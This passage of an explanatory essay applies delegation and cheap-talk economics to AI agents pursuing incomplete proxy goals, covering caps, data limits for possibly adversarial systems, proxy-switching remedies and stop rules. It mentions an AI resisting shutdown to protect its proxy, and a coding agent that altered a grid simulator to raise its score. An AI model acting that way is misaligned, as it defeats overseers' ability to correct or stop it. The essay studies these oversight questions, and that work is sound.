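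The researcher Ben Garfinkel raises a historical objection that doesn't depend on any of these models. Since the industrial revolution, societies have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has generally improved. This is good evidence against the claim that optimising incomplete measures usually makes people worse off. But the people who pursued those measures got tired, cared about things besides their targets, and could change the targets once they saw the damage. The history is a good guide to AI only to the extent that the same is true of AI systems and the people who oversee them.

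## Advice, authority and limits for an agent with an incomplete goal

According to delegation theory, a principal should let a mildly biased agent decide instead of asking for its advice, and should cap the agent's choice at 1 − b if the principal can commit to a cap. Both recommendations are for an agent like the homework teacher, who wants more homework for a class that needs more and would stop at θ + b. A teacher who cares only about test scores wants as much drill as possible for every class, so the school has to reconsider what to ask her, what to let her decide and how to limit her.

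### What she cannot credibly say

Suppose the school asks this teacher how much drill a class needs and then sets the drill time itself. If two answers led to different amounts of drill, she would always give the one that led to more. Every answer she gives must therefore lead to the same amount, which makes asking her useless. The homework teacher's advice was crude but useful, because she would find 65 minutes too much for a class that needs 20.

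Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves change the sender's payoff. They call this teacher's preferences state-independent because she ranks the school's decisions in the same order whatever the class is like. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the simplest case, in which the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, and no equilibrium conveys any information.

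### Comparisons she can credibly make

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that such a sender can always say something credible if she has information about two or more things and the receiver acts on an estimate of each.

Suppose the school sets drill time separately for reading and arithmetic. The amount each subject needs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the school sets each amount to its best estimate. The teacher wants total drill time to be as large as possible. If she says reading needs more, the school's estimates become 2/3 for reading and 1/3 for arithmetic. If she says arithmetic needs more, the estimates are reversed. The total is 1 in both cases, so she has no reason to lie. The school's expected loss, the sum of the squared errors for the two subjects, falls from 0.167 to 0.111.

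She can even tell the school the exact difference, d, between the two needs. The school then sets (1 + d)/2 for one subject and (1 − d)/2 for the other. They also add up to 1, and the expected loss falls to 0.083. She still cannot convey whether the total should be higher or lower than 1. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove a general version of this for senders whose payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates. With N dimensions, there is an equilibrium that reveals almost all the information on N − 1 of them.

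The weights don't have to be equal. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a news network gains from making either of two political scandals look serious, but gains four times as much from the first. If the audience took its comparisons at face value, the network would always play up the first scandal. In equilibrium, the audience discounts that message, so playing up the first scandal raises the estimate of its seriousness only from 0.5 to 0.56 and lowers the estimate for the second to 0.26. Playing up the second raises that estimate to 0.74 and lowers the first to 0.44, which gives the network the same payoff.

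Such a balance always exists, and the proof is short. With two topics, the sender can report which side of a line through the middle of the set of possible states contains the true state. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so if she preferred one message at the start, she prefers the other at the end. Her preference changes continuously as the line turns, so at some angle she is indifferent between the two messages and has no reason to lie.

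To find that angle, the receiver has to know what the sender wants. If the teacher secretly cares more about arithmetic, she will always say that arithmetic needs more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that advice can still be informative when the probability of such surprises is small. The unexpected kinds of sender then always make the same recommendation. The earlier *Comparative Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2004) gives conditions under which an expert can credibly rank several issues, as when a professor ranks students for an employer.

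The sender gains from making comparisons if she prefers the receiver's estimates to be extreme rather than average. For example, a salesperson paid for selling either of two products gains from telling a customer which is better, because the customer is then more likely to buy something. A sender who prefers balanced estimates loses from such comparisons and may prefer to stay silent, and there is always an equilibrium in which she says nothing informative.

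Extra dimensions help much less when the agent has a shifted ideal point. Levy and Razin's *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several dimensions and proves that, when the conflict is large enough, informative equilibria depend on assumptions that must hold exactly. This is compatible with Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem, because a sender with a very distant ideal point is almost, but not exactly, like one who always wants more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the sender's gain from lying in their equilibria approaches zero as her preferences approach state-independence. How reassuring this is depends on whether a real adviser would exploit very small gains.

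### When the omitted attribute competes for time

The school would most like advice on how to divide lessons between drill and discussion. But if the two share 20 hours, the school is choosing only the hours of drill, and the teacher always wants more of them, so nothing she says about the pupils' curiosity can credibly change that number. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, note that Chakraborty and Harbaugh's reasoning still implies that informative messages are possible here with at least three possible states, but that those messages may not change what the receiver does.

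If the timetable reserves ten hours each for drill and discussion, the teacher has no stake in what happens in the discussion lessons. She can report honestly on which topics interest the pupils, because her answer won't change the amount of drill. An agent whose proxy omits an attribute can be a credible source of information about that attribute, but only when the answer doesn't affect anything the agent wants.

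### Making the favourite recommendation less convincing

Lipnowski and Ravid study all senders with state-independent preferences, including those who advise on a single question with more than two possible decisions. In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and 0 if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is good.

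If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and one time in three when it is not. This recommendation is then right 75% of the time, which makes the lawmaker indifferent between following it and not, and he follows it half the time. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from recommending reform 2 and gets the same from recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes, so it has no reason to depart from its rule.

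Lipnowski and Ravid say that the sender gains credibility by degrading self-serving information. They prove that a sender can obtain a given payoff, higher than it would get by saying nothing, if and only if some way of informing the receiver yields at least that payoff after every message. Complete honesty would give the think tank at least 1 after every message, so it can obtain 1 without being completely honest. If the think tank could commit to its rule, the lawmaker could follow every recommendation and the think tank's expected payoff would rise to 5/3.

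The lawmaker benefits only when the think tank recommends reform 1, which happens a third of the time. When it recommends its favourite reform, he does no better than if he passed nothing. A principal who consults an adviser like this should therefore expect to learn most from recommendations that go against the adviser's interest.

Lipnowski and Ravid's broker cares only about fees but can still give useful advice. Because he earns a fee whether the investor buys or sells, he can credibly tell the investor whether to hold more or less than a certain amount. He could not advise the investor credibly if he were paid only for purchases. The cutoff doesn't depend on the fee, so a lower fee gives the investor the same information for less money.

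### Weighing alignment, accuracy and reach

Dessein argued for handing over the decision because the agent's action would then follow the state. The test-score teacher's action would not, because she chooses as much drill as she can for every class. Any gain from giving her authority has to come from something else, such as her skill in raising scores or options that only she has.

Herrmann and colleagues offer a general way to make this decision by comparing how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what it can do. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides alone, she opens it and expects 2. Bob knows one amount that the box does not contain. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or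 3 less than it is worth to her, which reduces her average to 1.92. His knowledge raises her average by 0.33 and his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs and differ only in reach. Alice can encounter three kinds of box, while Bob can encounter five, including two that always contain money. Alice expects 0.67 on her own and 1.90 if Bob acts for her, so she should let him act even if he charges her 1.20.

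In these examples, expected payoffs are a safer guide than Herrmann and colleagues' proposed score, which combines losses from wrong decisions with gains from right ones. In another example, the score favours delegating to an adviser who charges $50, although his choices earn Alice at most about $23 on average.

They also ask when a principal should be willing to let the agent make every decision, whatever it turns out to be. When the range of possible decisions is rich enough, she should do so only if, after learning the agent's beliefs and values, she would rank the available actions as it does. An agent that gives curiosity no weight cannot meet this condition, because some decision will offer a tiny gain in test skills for a large loss of curiosity. The homework teacher doesn't meet it either, but the school never loses more than b² by letting her make a decision about homework.

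The more harm a misaligned agent could do, the more confident the school needs to be before it delegates. Suppose the school starts at 3 on both test skills (x) and curiosity (y), with true utility x + y and 20 hours of lessons as before. It thinks that an AI agent either shares its true utility or cares only about x, and it can either give the agent full discretion or leave things as they are. An agent that shares its goal would raise true utility from 6 to 6.64. If curiosity can fall no lower than 0, the school should delegate if it is at least 73% sure that the agent shares its goal. It needs to be 95% sure if the floor is −10, and more than 99% sure if the floor is −100. An agent that can push curiosity lower can therefore be a much worse choice, even if it is just as likely to be aligned.

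Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could also learn from experience by delegating some decisions and comparing the results. They warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also requires her to observe her true utility after each decision, which she cannot do if nobody measures curiosity.

### An AI that may be an adversary

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who does not know whether an AI system wants what she wants or the opposite. The system chooses which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but the system can see more about individuals. She decides how many patients it must treat in each group and how informative its data can be.

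Suppose treatment would help four ninths of a group, and the designer lets the system treat that many people, with unrestricted data. The result is 4/9 in the best case, where the system treats exactly the right people, and −4/9 in the worst, where the treatment harms everyone who receives it. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted data, each unit of improvement in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit, so changing the number of treatments doesn't improve the trade-off. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not use the system.

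Limiting the data works better. Suppose the designer gives the system only data that cannot identify any subgroup in which fewer than a third of patients would benefit, and lets it treat one sixth of the group. The best case is then 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. If she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8, this version is worth 1/36 to her, compared with −1/9 for the unrestricted version.

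The best restrictions on data depend on whether treatment is likely to help the group. If it is unlikely to help, the designer should allow data that can identify people who would clearly benefit, but limit data that can identify people whom treatment would clearly harm. If it is likely to help, she should do the reverse. She should rely on the system most where the share who benefit is close to one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment benefits 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of the people in three age groups. As the designer becomes more cautious, she takes decisions away from the system first in the 1/10 group, then in the 7/10 group, and last in the 4/9 group.

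An agent with an incomplete goal falls between a fully aligned agent and an adversary, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. How well their worst case describes such an agent depends on what its proxy rewards. If the proxy rewards only the number of patients treated, fixing that number leaves the agent no reason to prefer one patient over another. If it rewards revenue, and the patients who pay most would benefit least, the agent will choose much as an adversary would.

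### Where to put a cap

Unlike an adversary, which does harm from its first decision, the agent that cares only about x starts with harmless improvements, provided that it cuts curiosity only when this allows it to raise x. A cap can therefore keep much of the benefit and prevent most of the harm. The table shows what happens if the school starts at (3, 3), with four of its 20 hours unused.

| Cap on x | Hours of drill | Final y | True utility |
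|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 10 | 3 | 6.32 |
| 3.58 | 12 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 18.4 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| None, with the floor of y at 0 | 19 | 0 | 4.25 |

The school's ideal is 3.32 for each attribute, but 3.58 is a better cap on x. The agent will not spend unused hours on curiosity, so the school may as well let it spend all of them on drill. Above 3.58, the agent has to take time from discussion. Raising x further then lowers y by 1.5 points per point of x at first, by 4 when x reaches 4, and by more than 11 when x reaches 4.2.

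With the homework teacher, the school could calculate the best cap from b alone. Here it also needs to know how much time is unused and how much y the agent gives up for x. If the school had started with 8 hours of drill and 12 of discussion, with no time unused, the best cap would have been 3.32. If it had started with 12 hours of drill and 8 of discussion, the best cap would have been the existing level of x, and the agent would have been no use.

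A principal who lacks this information can still set a low cap. From (3, 3), any cap between 3 and 4 leaves the school at least as well off as before, however low curiosity could fall. When in doubt, the school should keep the cap close to the current level of x, because setting it too low forgoes part of a gain of at most 0.58, while setting it too high can lead to a far larger loss. None of this holds for a wasteful agent, which could stay below the cap and still destroy curiosity for no gain.

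### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies that make more use of the agent. They assume compactness, as in their main theorem. They also assume that true utility and resource use are smooth functions, that marginal utility never increases, and that marginal resource use never decreases.

Their simplest remedy, like the fixed timetable, holds every omitted attribute at its current level. With a suitable proxy, the principal then cannot end up worse off than under the status quo. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting these attributes, which are presumably numerous and unknown.

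Another remedy lets the principal intervene at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. This guarantees her nothing if the agent may be wasteful. If the agent wastes nothing, she should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the resource benefits her most. Any small enough change that raises this proxy also raises her true utility, because the agent takes resources only from attributes where they are worth less to her.

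This guarantee also requires that the agent change the world slowly compared with how often the principal intervenes, and that it not stop her from changing its proxy.

At (3, 3), the school's two attributes have equal sensitivity, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the agent could do some good with the unused hours. Suppose the school makes x the proxy anyway. When drill reaches 12 hours and discussion still has 8, an hour is worth more in discussion, so the school makes y the proxy instead, and the agent moves time from drill back to discussion. When each has 10 hours, true utility is 6.64, the highest possible. The school must switch the agent off at that point, or the agent will start to sacrifice test skills for curiosity.

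With more attributes, changing the proxy can stall before reaching the best outcome. Suppose a school has four subjects, and each subject's level depends on its weekly hours in the same way as x. Three subjects get 8 hours and the fourth gets 12, and the proxy can include only two subjects at a time. The three 8-hour subjects tie for the highest sensitivity, so the theorem no longer guarantees improvement, even though dividing the hours equally would be better.

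Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's third remedy combines the other two. The principal puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, makes the agent hold the rest fixed, and repeats this with a new pair each time. In the example, the agent first moves hours between a subject with 8 and the one with 12 until each has 10. Further rounds bring all four subjects closer to 9 hours each, the best division. They prove that the process converges to the principal's best outcome, but it needs the assumptions of both other remedies, and they accept that each would be hard to put into practice.

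Neth objects that these remedies require the principal to measure the things she used a proxy to avoid measuring. If the proxy changes, any attribute may have to be part of it at some point. To choose the right attributes, she must know how sensitive true utility is to each one. To hold the others fixed, she must be able to tell when they change. A school that could use curiosity as a proxy in the second step could have told the agent to maximise x + y from the start.

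This objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are expensive to measure. A school might not be able to assess curiosity every day but could send an observer to lessons once a term, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results indicate how to use that information. The agent would then have to work slowly enough that little could go wrong between visits. Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent proxy failure. He also considers having the agent do well on several proxies at once, a technique from machine learning, but notes that a set of proxies can still miss something important.

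### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule that needs less information. The principal gives the agent the best proxy she can construct, stops the agent when true utility starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. She needs to know only whether things are improving or getting worse, so she doesn't have to measure each attribute or even know how good the outcome is.

This rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, since true utility may fall from the beginning. If the agent wastes nothing and the school reacts immediately, the rule achieves as much as the best cap. The agent fills the unused hours, true utility reaches 6.58, and the school stops it as soon as it takes time from discussion. The school doesn't need to work out beforehand how much y will fall for each point of x gained.

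A delay changes this. Suppose the agent fills the unused hours and then each week moves another hour from discussion to drill. True utility falls by only 0.08 in the first week, which a school could easily miss. If the school stops the agent after two weeks, true utility is 6.39. After four weeks it is back at 6, and after six it is 5.17. The decline is hardest to notice at first, when stopping would do the most good, and test scores keep rising throughout.

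Neth raises other difficulties. The effects of pursuing a proxy may take time to appear. Something else, such as a natural disaster, may cause the decline, and the principal might then stop an agent that was helping. An institution may have legal reasons to continue. An AI system may also resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of this in language models, though he says it is unclear how much of it is role-play. An agent that cares only about x has a motive to resist whenever being switched off would leave x lower. Neth still considers this problem easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

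### Forbidding activities

Employers face a similar measurement problem, and they often respond by banning activities. Holmström and Milgrom study an employee who can spend working time on personal business. They assume an employer finds it easier to ban an activity than to limit it. For example, many offices ban personal phone calls during working hours because a rule that allowed calls for 2% of the day would be much harder to enforce.

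Suppose an hour of a teacher's school work is worth 1 to the school, and t hours of private tutoring during the working day are worth 2√t to her. If the school pays her a bonus of w for each hour of school work, she tutors for 1/w² hours, after which more tutoring is worth less to her than the bonus she would give up. With a bonus of 0.8, she tutors for about 1.6 hours, which is worth 2.5 to her and costs the school 1.6, so the school should allow it and can recover its loss through a lower salary. With a bonus of 0.4, she tutors for 6.25 hours, which is worth 5 to her and costs the school 6.25, so the school should ban it.

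Employers who offer weak incentives therefore need strict rules. If the school can't measure a teacher's work well, it should keep her bonus small, and it then has to restrict what else she does. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission often has more freedom during the day than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. An employer may even do best to ban the more valuable of two outside activities, if that is the one employees would spend too long on.

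Unlike the remedies that Neth criticises, a ban doesn't require the principal to measure the attribute she wants to protect. The school can forbid the test-score teacher to use discussion lessons for drill without measuring curiosity. The teacher could still run those lessons badly, since the rule protects only the time set aside for them. But the rule makes it harder for her to sacrifice curiosity for test scores, and an observer can check that she follows it by looking into the classroom.

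The school does have to know that discussion matters and how the teacher might take time from it. Holmström and Milgrom's employer chooses which activities to allow from a known, finite list. A capable AI agent may find ways to raise its proxy that nobody has listed, as the coding agent did when it changed the electricity grid's simulator. A principal can instead forbid everything she has not expressly allowed, but she then gives up any good solutions she didn't think of, which may have been her main reason for using a more capable agent.
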